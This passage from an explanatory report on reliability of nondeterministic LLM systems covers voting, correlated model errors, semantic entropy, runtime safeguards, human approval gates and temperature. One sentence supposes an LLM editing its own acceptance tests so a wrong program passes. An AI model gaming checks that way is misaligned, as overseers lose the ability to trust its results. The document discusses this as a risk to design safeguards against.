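| Lower temperature | The chance of unlikely tokens | Wrong answers with a high probability; sensitivity to wording |
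| Greedy decoding | All sampling | Numerical nondeterminism; systematic errors; sensitivity to wording |
| Top-k and top-p | Tokens outside a group of likely candidates | The random choice within that group, including wrong tokens |
| Schema or list | The form of the output | Which permitted answer the model gives, and whether it is right |
| Approved answers | The text that users can receive | Wrong matches; answers that have gone out of date |
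| Consistency training | Differences between equivalent wordings | Sampling; errors that all the wordings share |
| Average or likeliest action | Random movements by a controller | Sensor noise; harmful averages; places that look alike |

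## Combining several outputs and using disagreement as a warning

An operator can also let the output vary, run the system several times on each input, and combine the results. Software can return the most common answer, or it can flag the case for human review when the answers disagree. Both methods work well against errors that appear in only some runs, but poorly against errors that recur. They also need some variation, and a model at temperature zero gives nearly the same answer every time.

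### Majority voting

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version for LLMs. The model answers a question many times with sampling switched on, writing out its reasoning each time, and software returns the most common final answer. The idea is that different sound arguments lead to the same answer more often than mistaken ones do. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B solved 74.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 56.5% with greedy decoding. Weighting each vote by the reply's probability did no better, because the model gave right and wrong replies similar probabilities. A smaller model, UL2-20B, failed every time at joining the last letters of four words, even with 40 votes.

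Those models are obsolete, but the arithmetic of voting is not. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 80% of runs. The majority of five independent runs is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If the model is right on 40% of runs, the same calculation gives 0.32. With more runs, the first figure approaches 1 and the second approaches 0. Voting therefore removes run-to-run error when the model is right on most runs, but turns it into systematic error when the model is wrong on most.

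More votes can lower overall accuracy. Suppose 70% of questions are of the first, easy kind and 30% are of the second, hard kind. One run gets 68% right, five get 75% and nine get 77%, but 101 runs get only 71%. Once almost all the easy questions are right, extra votes only remove the correct answers that came up by chance on the hard ones.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that voting does better when wrong answers differ from each other. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and three wrong ones have 20% each, a vote over five runs picks the right answer about 51% of the time (with ties broken at random), and a vote over many runs almost always does. A dose has many possible wrong values, so errors may scatter like this, unless one mistake, such as reading a weight in pounds as kilograms, accounts for most of them.

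Voting on free text requires someone to decide which answers count as the same. Numbers can be averaged, except where good answers lie on either side of a bad one, as when averaging a left swerve and a right swerve steers a car into the obstacle. An agent that orders drugs has to vote before it places an order, because it can't place five orders and then choose among them.

Voting over repeated samples brought little benefit in a recent medical test. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested open LLMs on 200 written multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm or delay. For eight of the models, the researchers compared one greedy answer with a vote, usually over 20 samples. With voting, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.0%, and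 high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%. The models gave the same answer on nearly every run, so voting could remove few errors.

### Why extra runs stop helping

The same limit applies to averages. If each of n outputs has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two outputs have correlation r, the variance of the average error is

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives this formula for right-or-wrong answers. As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, but s² × r stays the same no matter how many runs the operator adds.

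Suppose an LLM's dose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2 mg across patients, and the errors of any two runs have a correlation of r = 0.5. Averaging three runs reduces the standard deviation to 1.63 mg, five runs to 1.55 mg and 20 runs to 1.45 mg. More runs can never reduce it below 1.41 mg. If the errors were independent, 20 runs would reduce it to 0.45 mg.

### Programs that failed together

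Long before LLMs, engineers used N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 uses, independently of the others, two or more fail together about three times in a million uses.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million inputs. Six programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded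 on more than 99% of inputs, but on some inputs eight of the 27 failed at once. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), at least two programs failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent.

Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately still find the same parts of a problem difficult and mishandle the same unusual inputs. Their result means that multiplying the versions' failure rates makes the combined system look much safer than it is, but it doesn't mean that three versions are worse than one.

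In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with programs by AI coding agents from five vendors. Shape of Code compares the results:

| Programs | Expected joint failures if independent | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students' did, but those in Pascal and Rust still failed together about 70 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The nearly equal totals suggest that the programs in all three languages failed on mostly the same inputs.

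A developer can't easily prove that two particular versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 uses, independence implies that they fail together once in ten billion uses. By the rule of three, confirming that rate takes about 30 billion trials without a joint failure, which is as many as testing the pair directly would take.

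### Different LLMs, the same mistakes

Using LLMs from different companies reduces shared errors, but only partly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing every model in a group with a more accurate one may therefore make the group's remaining errors more alike.

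Newer tests had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, votes among the top models scored only modestly higher than the best one. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports that among 17 models that answer questions about images, the majority outvoted the best model's correct answer on 2.5% of questions. Five of the 17 belonged to one family and tended to make the same mistakes.

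Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model fails at once, which limits how accurate any vote among them can be. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, though 17 is a small count and a faulty answer key would produce the same result. Multiple-choice tests can hide such failures, because with four options and dozens of models, at least one usually guesses right. At least one model chose the right option on each of 79 science questions, but without the options, every model was wrong on ten of them.

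Chen also compared repeated samples from one strong model with single answers from different models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between samples from the same model and 0.42 between different models. Votes among three different models beat votes among three samples by 2.7 percentage points on average. This advantage depended on the models being similarly accurate. When Chen tried every trio from 15 models of mixed quality, the vote on hard questions scored on average ten points below the trio's best member, because two weak models can outvote a strong one.

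Chen proves that correlations between pairs do not determine how often a whole group fails. Imagine two trios of models that each answer 100 yes-or-no questions:

| Questions on which | Trio X | Trio Y |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Any given pair is wrong together | 6 | 6 |
| All three are wrong | 0 | 6 |
| The majority is wrong | 18 | 6 |
| The majority is wrong and nobody dissents | 0 | 6 |

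The trios have identical pairwise correlations, but X's majority answer is wrong three times as often as Y's. When X's majority is wrong, though, one model always disagrees, which warns the operator, while Y's wrong answers are all unanimous and give no warning. An operator who plans to send disagreements to a person might therefore prefer X. Operators can only find out which kind of trio they have by testing all three models on the same questions.

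### A fleet of copies

Shared errors also matter when many sites use the same system, because all the sites can fail at once. Suppose a drug's label changes and 1,000 hospitals ask the same question about it. All of them use copies of one deterministic model, which is wrong on 1% of such questions. There is a 99% chance that no hospital gets a wrong answer and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. If the hospitals instead used systems that each failed independently 1% of the time, about ten would get a wrong answer, which is also the average with the shared model.

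The identical copies are worse if harm grows faster than the number of errors. A national poisons service that can treat 30 overdoses a day could nearly always handle those caused by the independent systems, but it could not cope if all 1,000 hospitals made the mistake at once. If a single failure is enough for a disaster, the independent systems are worse. If 1,000 laboratories each had an independent 1% chance of releasing a dangerous virus, at least one release would be almost certain, whereas with identical systems there would be a 99% chance of none.

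Identical copies can also be better if the hospitals ask over several weeks, because the first one to notice the error can warn the rest, and one correction repairs every copy. Scattered errors are harder to recognise as a pattern. But the repeatable exploit that worried Joshi and colleagues would work on every copy, and an attacker could use it everywhere before anyone issued a warning.

Sampling spreads errors across a fleet only when the model is sometimes right. If it always gets a certain question wrong, 1,000 copies will all fail on that question even with sampling. Buying from different suppliers spreads errors further. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used an LLM picked at random, the figure was about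 20%. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, it would have been 0.3%. Similarly, a patient who seeks a second opinion may get the same wrong answer if both hospitals use the same model, or two models with similar errors.

### Disagreement as a warning

A disagreement between two versions can't be settled by majority vote, but it can still serve as a warning. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself after a set delay if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. The crew could land safely without the system. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. Neither system needed a way to identify the faulty program, because each had a safe state to fall back on.

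With LLMs, the difficulty is to separate disagreement about the facts from differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues proposed semantic entropy for this purpose in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The software samples several answers and groups those that mean the same, using another model to check whether each answer implies the other. It then calculates

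entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose the pharmacist's LLM gives ten differently worded replies. Seven recommend 5 mg, two ask for the patient's weight and one recommends 50 mg. The entropy is 0.80. If all ten recommended 5 mg, it would be zero, although the wordings still differed. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give 2.30 in both cases.

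The measure doesn't reflect how much the differences matter. If five replies recommended 5 mg and five recommended 50 mg, the entropy would be 0.69, lower than in the first example, even though half the replies would now recommend an overdose. A hospital could add an alarm for any reply that recommends more than the maximum dose.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a measure based on wording. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 20% of right answers would catch about 62% of wrong ones. That could help a pharmacist decide what to check, but it would be inadequate as the only safeguard. The models tested were small or old by current standards.

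Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch answers that change arbitrarily between runs, and acknowledged that it does not detect errors a model makes consistently. This limitation mattered in the radiology test, where Wind and colleagues converted the entropy of repeated answers into a confidence score, with 100% meaning that every run chose the same option. Across 34 models, confidence averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. An alarm for any answer with confidence below 80% would have missed two thirds of the high-risk errors.

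Comparing different models did not solve the problem either. One trio in the same test combined Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1. When all three received the same retrieved reference text, their majority answer was wrong on 13% of questions, and all three chose the same wrong option on 9%. Without the text, the majority was wrong slightly more often (14.5%), but all three chose the same wrong option less often (7%). The shared text may have led them to the same mistakes.

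### Answering only when runs agree

An operator can make the system answer only when enough runs agree, and pass every other case to a person. According to Rabanser and colleagues, aviation and nuclear engineers similarly switch a system to a safe mode when uncertainty passes a threshold. The table shows this rule applied to the earlier mix of questions. For 70% of those questions, the model is right on 80% of runs, and for the other 30%, it is right on 40% of runs.

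| Agreement required | Questions answered | Error rate among answers | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 25% | 25 |
| 4 of 5 | 65% | 16% | 11 |
| 5 of 5 | 26% | 9% | 2 |

The strictest rule removes about 90% of the wrong answers but leaves 74 questions for the staff. Almost all the remaining errors come from the hard questions, where five runs sometimes agree on the wrong answer.

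The consistency test that Pinhanez and colleagues used, at least nine matching answers in ten runs, can serve as such a rule. At a temperature of 0.3, the Llama 3 8B base model passed this test on 53% of general knowledge questions, and 81% of the accepted answers were right. At 1.0, it passed on only 11%, but 94% of those answers were right. The larger Llama 3.3 70B passed on 94% of questions even at 1.0, and 17% of its accepted answers were wrong, so the rule hardly lowered that model's error rate.

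Answers that stay the same across runs can even be less accurate than the model's answers overall. On medical exam questions at a temperature of 0.7, the small model BioMistral 7B was right on 33% of all runs but on only 20% of the questions it answered consistently. A model that habitually chose the same letter would produce this pattern. An operator should therefore measure the error rate among accepted answers on representative cases before relying on agreement.

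The rule also works only if someone is available to take the rejected cases. A pharmacist can look up a dose, but a car keeps moving if its system doesn't choose between braking and steering. A system like the car's needs a default action that is safe in most situations.

### The cost in computation and delay

Five runs take roughly five times the computation of one, although they can share the work of reading the prompt. Semantic entropy also requires comparing the answers with each other. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes up to 90 short runs of another model, though grouping the answers as they arrive reduces the number of runs.

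The extra delay is smaller if the runs happen in parallel. In the radiology test, voting increased the average time per question by 9% to 21%, for example from 42.0 to 46.8 seconds. The system must wait for the slowest run unless the earlier ones already settle the result. A vote of five can stop once three runs agree, and the nine-in-ten rule can reject a question if the first three runs all give different answers.

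The same amount of computing may achieve more if used for something other than combining outputs. For the eight radiology models, voting without reference text cut the rate of high-risk errors by 0.3 percentage points. Giving the models retrieved text and running them once cut the rate by 2.0 points, from 9.4% to 7.4%, and took an average of 45.7 seconds.

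## Putting fixed safeguards around a variable model

Engineers can also let the model's output vary and restrict its effects with a fixed safeguard, a conventional, deterministic component that checks, limits or overrides what the model proposes. If a safeguard stopped every dangerous action, variation in the model's answers would not affect safety. Few safeguards do, so anyone relying on one has to know which dangers it covers and what happens when it intervenes.

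### A simple controller in reserve

The simplex architecture has three parts, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains. A high-performance controller, which nobody has shown to be safe, normally runs the machine. A simpler controller, designed for dangerous situations, is kept in reserve. A monitor determines when to switch between them. Engineers first used this design to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment. The broader term "runtime assurance" also covers systems that adjust a command instead of switching controllers. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, whose complex flight controller runs alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

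The monitor has to act before the danger arrives. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the example of a car approaching a wall. A car that has not hit the wall may already be going too fast to stop. At speed v, with brakes that slow it by a at most, it needs a distance of

v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must start braking at least 27 metres from the wall.

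The guarantee depends on the monitor, the brakes and the formula, so it holds whatever the main controller does. The main controller could sample its actions at random, and its developer could retrain it without repeating the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also notes that the design limits a learned controller's authority but does not verify the controller. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, and see runtime assurance as an addition to that confidence.

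In the best-known success, the main controller was a human. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and runtime assurance is the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. The standards body ASTM has published recommendations for certifying such systems.

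Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler system, which mixes two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ is close to 0 far from a limit and rises to 1 at the limit. When it reaches 0.4, for example, the pilot's command has a weight of 60%. The backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. In September 2024, the system flew on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, with a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet in one test. Pilots deliberately tried to break the limits, and the system passed all 14 tests.

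Fourteen successes are weak statistical evidence, because a system that failed 19% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing all fourteen tests. The case for the system rests mainly on a mathematical proof, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. A human flew every test, although VISTA can fly under AI control.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to neural networks. In its case study of groups of F-16s, the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the design provably prevented collisions. The design checks the backup controller's commands while the system runs, so even the backup can be one that nobody could verify in advance.

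Designers must also decide when the main controller gets control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently. Their version returns control to the main controller and retrains it to behave more safely. They tried it on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas controller. With the pancreas, a permanent switch after one bad command would leave the patient without the better controller.

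### Permitted actions and ranges

A simpler safeguard accepts only actions on a fixed list, or numbers within a fixed range. In another of the VISTA tests, the software limited the commanded g-force to between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled the stick hard enough to request far more than 4 g. The command never went above the limit, but the measured force exceeded it by fractions of a g because the aircraft took time to respond. Designers should therefore set the limit somewhat short of the point where harm begins.

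When a request is out of range, the software can replace it with the nearest permitted value or reject it. Replacing it works for a control stick, since a pilot who asks for 7 g probably wants the most the aircraft is allowed to give. With drug doses, the software should reject the request and tell somebody. If an LLM proposes 50 mg and the maximum is 10 mg, lowering it to 10 mg turns an obvious error into a plausible dose, which may still be twice what the patient needs.

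Limits on single actions also miss harm that builds up. An agent that orders 10 mg every hour never breaks a limit of 10 mg per dose, but the patient gets 240 mg in a day. The software also needs a limit on the daily total, and that total has to include doses that nurses gave without the agent.

Limits on an agent's actions don't necessarily make its runs more alike. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* cites experiments by Dhage on agents performing regulated tasks. Restricting the order of steps, forcing the choice of tool and checking the output had mixed effects on repeatability when used alone. In most configurations, the remaining variation disappeared only when software also checked the agent's whole plan against a schema before the agent could use any tool.

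### Programs that people review and freeze

An LLM can also write a program that people review and test before the system enters service, so that only the program runs afterwards. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* gives the example of Compiled AI, a system by Trooskens and colleagues that uses the LLM only in a preparatory phase and then runs the validated result deterministically. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X similarly uses stored tables produced in advance, although by an optimisation program instead of an LLM.

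Suppose a hospital wants to calculate doses of one drug from a patient's weight and kidney function. An LLM writes three different programs, and a pharmacist and a programmer choose one. If the program accepts weights in whole kilograms from 1 to 200 and five categories of kidney function, it has only 1,000 possible inputs. The hospital can test the program on every input and compare the results with doses that pharmacists have worked out separately. Once the hospital has frozen the program, variation in the LLM's output no longer affects the doses.

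The people who set the acceptance tests must prevent the LLM from editing them, because it might otherwise get a wrong program accepted by changing the tests. Like a stored answer, the program needs a new review whenever the dosing guidance changes.

A frozen program repeats any remaining error every time it receives the same input. AI-written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, so reviewers who compare two of them may find that both give the same wrong answer. Frozen programs are also unsuitable for tasks that nobody can express in code, such as interpreting a patient's description of pain.

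### Human approval

When no program can judge a proposal, a person can approve or reject it before it takes effect. Coding agents implement this safeguard in different ways, according to *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, which compares their documentation as of October 2026. OpenAI's Codex requires approval for tool calls marked as destructive. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users choose which classes of action need approval, and it does not automatically approve certain critical deletions. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate copy of the code with restricted network access, and it cannot approve or merge its own changes. The comparison does not measure how many harmful actions the approvals stop.

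Approving each action lets a person stop harm early, but it produces many approval requests. Copilot's method produces one request for a whole piece of work, which is safe only if the work has no outside effects before the review. A coding agent can meet this condition by working on a copy of the program, but an agent treating a patient has no copy to work on.

A human reviewer is not strictly a fixed safeguard, because the same person may reject a proposal on Monday morning and approve an identical one on Friday afternoon. Claude Code can also delegate some approvals to a second model, which adds another source of variation.

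### The Deterministic Envelope

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* proposes a general design, the Deterministic Envelope, that can include any of these checks. People first decide which properties of the result matter and which conditions it must meet. The LLM then starts from an approved state, such as the current version of a program, and can take any approach within set permissions. An exit check compares the result with the conditions. A result that passes becomes the new approved state, and one that fails is not adopted.

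The paper illustrates this with a payment program that has to reject invalid bank account numbers. A check applies seven conditions, including that all existing tests still pass, that the program uses no unapproved software library and that the acceptance tests are unchanged. In the first of three hypothetical runs, the program passes. In the second, it uses an unapproved library, so the check rejects it even though it may work. In the third, the program is written differently from the first but also passes, and the two count as equivalent because they agree on every property that matters.

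Nobody has tested whether the design makes real processes more stable or easier to trace. The paper describes its example as conceptual and gives no general method for working out which properties matter. In that example, if the requirement doesn't mention account numbers in lower-case letters, one accepted program may allow them and another may reject them. The exit check also can't undo an email or payment that the LLM has already sent, so such actions need their own check beforehand.

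The paper's advice on how much freedom to allow depends on how easily people can check a result and undo its effects:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Can be undone | Give the LLM wide freedom and accept results automatically | Accept results, then check samples or review them later |
| Cannot be undone | Give it little freedom and check strictly before acting | Have a person approve, or don't use an LLM while the system is running |

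Most treatment decisions belong in the bottom row. Checking whether a drug suits a patient with four illnesses is harder than checking that a dose is below the maximum.

### Going back to conventional automation

An operator who adds AI to a plant can keep the old control system as the safeguard. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to make sure any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. They also recommend setting thresholds for performance and safety, below which the plant returns to systems without AI. Staff should update their existing safety procedures to cover how the AI can fail and how to bypass it.

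Suppose a waterworks uses a model to schedule its pumps for hours when electricity is cheap. The old controller, which responds to floats in the tank, stays connected and takes over if the water level falls below 40% or rises above 90%, or if the model's command arrives more than five seconds late. As long as that controller works and the pumps can keep up with demand, variation in the model's commands may change the electricity bill but cannot empty the tank.

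Manual control is a safe alternative only if the staff can still do it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills needed for manual control. They suggest training operators to check the AI against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors, and to know what to do when its output is wrong. A plant could also schedule regular shifts without the AI.

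### A failure budget

A failure budget estimates how often harm gets past a safeguard. Let h be the probability that the model proposes a harmful action, c the share of those proposals that are of a kind the safeguard covers, and m the share of covered proposals that it misses. The rate of harmful actions per decision is then

h × [(1 − c) + c × m]

Suppose the model proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 decisions and the safeguard misses 1% of the harmful actions it covers. If it covers every kind of harmful action, one gets through in every 100,000 decisions. If 10% of the harmful proposals are of a kind it doesn't cover, the rate is 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 1 in 9,200. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a day would then let through about 40 harmful actions a year instead of about four.

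| Starting from 90% coverage | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 9,200 decisions |
| The safeguard misses half as many covered proposals | 1 in 9,600 |
| The model makes half as many harmful proposals | 1 in 18,300 |
| Coverage rises to 99% | 1 in 50,000 |

The model's randomness doesn't appear in the formula, so switching off sampling helps only if it lowers h. To match the gain from raising coverage to 99%, it would have to prevent about 82% of the harmful proposals. A reduction that large is unlikely in most systems because many errors recur on every run.

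Automatic braking in cars shows how incomplete a safeguard's coverage can be. Bloomfield and Rushby report that in tests by the American Automobile Association, current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

The value of m must also be measured on the harmful proposals the model actually makes. Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply the failure rates of a system and its guard, since the two may fail together, as separately written programs do. Suppose half of a car's harmful proposals occur in fog, where its safeguard misses 20% of them instead of 1%. Even with full coverage, a harmful action would get through about once in 9,500 decisions.

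Randomness does matter if the system asks the model for another proposal after each rejection. Suppose the model proposes a different harmful action each time, and the safeguard has an independent 1% chance of missing each one. After ten attempts, there is about a 10% chance that at least one has got through. A deterministic model given the same input would repeat its proposal and be rejected again, provided nothing else had changed. The designer can limit this risk by allowing only one or two attempts before the system switches to its fallback.

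### Where safeguards fail

A safeguard can only enforce rules that somebody has written. A guard against collisions, for example, will not stop a car from blocking a fire engine. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco has reported dozens of cases in which robotaxis interfered with emergency services. Engineers can look for such hazards in advance by asking what would happen if each output were late, wrong or missing, but they will not find every one.

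Some rules are also impossible to check without AI. A conventional navigation system can detect when a drone has left its permitted airspace, so engineers can build a dependable guard for that limit. But a guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to recognise them. Before an Uber self-driving car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, its software kept switching its label for her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and others, so it never predicted her path. A guard that relied on those labels would have had the same faulty information.

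A safeguard also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually stop, and an aircraft can circle. But stopping on a railway crossing is more dangerous than driving on, and a patient with a severe infection may die if the software blocks every antibiotic. In such cases the designer has to compare the harm from intervening with the harm from letting the model act.

Safeguards can also intervene needlessly. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90% of harmful proposals and 1% of harmless ones. If 990 out of a million proposals are harmful, it blocks 891 of those and 9,990 harmless ones, so 92% of its interventions are needless. Pilots have the same problem with Auto GCAS. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) defines a nuisance as an intervention that is unnecessary, badly timed or interruptive. Auto GCAS reduces nuisances by waiting until after a human pilot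 would have acted.

Nuclear plants deal with this by adding a layer. The normal control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it when it drifts towards a limit, and a shutdown system acts if the limitation system fails. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest something similar for cars. If the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, a simple emergency guard would detect only an obstruction and brake hard. A safety system between the two could change lanes earlier, so the emergency guard would rarely have to act. This middle system can use AI because the emergency guard remains as a backup.

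Human reviewers get tired, and they seldom see a harmful proposal. If each review takes 30 seconds and one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer sees one, on average, in just over eight hours of work. Suppose an alert reviewer catches 90% of harmful proposals and a tired one catches 50%. The rate of harmful actions then rises from 1 in 10,000 decisions to 1 in 2,000 when the reviewer is tired. A hospital could send reviewers only the proposals for actions that cannot be undone, and occasionally insert known errors to measure how many they catch.

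The safeguard's own software can be wrong too. A second copy would protect against a broken circuit but not against a wrong rule, since both copies would contain it. According to *GURU* (2026), which describes learned agents supervised by a rules engine and validated conventional programs, such shared software faults are the main concern about digital controls in nuclear plants failing together.

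### When the check is complete

In formally checked mathematics, a model can vary freely and the checking software will never accept a false proof, as long as that software is sound. A proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, spells out every step, and a small program tests each one against fixed logical rules. If a model finds a valid proof on only 1% of attempts, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one. The failed attempts waste computing time but do no other harm. Variation is useful here, since a deterministic model would repeat the same failed attempt.

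On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, the company says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Readers of the Lean proofs don't need to know how many attempts the model made or at what temperature, but they still need to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem they care about, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of an easier theorem.

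Physical safety rarely has such a check. Nobody can list everything that would make a car journey or a treatment unsafe, the way mathematicians can state a theorem completely. Time is often short, and a failed attempt may injure someone. Even where engineers can prove a machine safe, the proof is about a mathematical description of it. For example, a proof that a car can stop from 20 metres per second within 25 metres assumes that its brakes can slow it at 8 metres per second squared. On ice, they might slow it at only 2 metres per second squared, and the car would need 100 metres.

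## What is lost in usefulness and creativity

A common objection to restricting randomness is that it makes a model less useful and less creative. This could mean three different losses. The first is variety, or how many different answers someone gets by asking the same question repeatedly. The second is the quality of the best answer among many tries, which matters when someone can check the answers and keep the best. The third is originality, or whether readers find an answer new and worth having.

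A system can lose variety, value or originality and keep the other two. For example, a model that printed random words would produce varied output with no value. If a model always returned the same brilliant poem, its output would have no variety, though the first reader might find the poem highly original.

### Measuring each loss

Researchers often measure variety with embeddings, lists of numbers that software computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Similarity is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. Researchers can also count the answers that differ in a way the user would care about. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee et al., 2025) treated two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with new character names and the same plot did not count. A classifier trained to make this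 judgment agreed with human labels 79% of the time according to the paper's main text and 71% according to its appendix, so small differences between models mean little.

They also combined variety with quality. Suppose a user who has read an answer asks for another with probability p. The score for k answers is

(1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × u(i)

where u(i) is the quality of answer i on a scale of 1 to 10, or zero if it repeats an earlier one. With p = 0.8 and ten answers, a model that gives two different answers of quality 8 and then repeats itself scores 3.2. A model that gives ten different answers of quality 4 scores 4. Someone who needs only one answer should prefer the model with the lower score.

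Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, is the usual measure of the best answer among many tries. Measuring originality requires human judges, who often disagree.

### Does temperature make a model creative?

People sometimes call temperature the creativity setting. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* by giving the now-obsolete Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from almost zero to 2. Thirty-six people each rated five of 31 stories on five-point scales for novelty, typicality, how well the story held together and how easy it was to follow. They rated novelty and typicality by comparison with the greedy story, which the model wrote by always choosing the most likely next token.

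Each one-point rise in temperature raised a story's novelty rating by 0.31 and its difficulty rating, for how hard it was to follow, by 0.24. Going from zero to 2 would make a story about 0.6 points more novel and 0.5 points harder to follow. The novelty estimate had a standard error of 0.14, so the true effect could be close to zero. Raters also agreed least about novelty. They compared each story with the greedy one, so a story could be rated novel for differing from that one without being original.

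Temperature had a clearer effect on variety. At the lowest setting, the model could produce only two different stories. At 0.33, the wording already differed greatly from the greedy story. Higher settings added little to that difference and mainly made unusual stories appear sooner. A designer may therefore get much of the variety at a low temperature, and loses most of it only close to zero.

Newer work also gives temperature a modest role. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), six open models were asked to name words as unrelated to each other as possible. Across temperatures from 0.9 to 1.2, each model's ten most common words made up an average of 25.5% of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common in all three model families. Adjusting the models' internal values cut the share by about ten percentage points. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) warns that a diversity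 score that rises with temperature is not evidence of creativity. Temperature directly controls how spread out the probabilities are, so the rise shows only that the score works.

### What training removes

A model's training limits the variety of its answers more than a moderate temperature does. *NoveltyBench* took ten answers from each of 20 models at a temperature of 1, so the differences in the table come from the models.

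| Model | Different answers in ten | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
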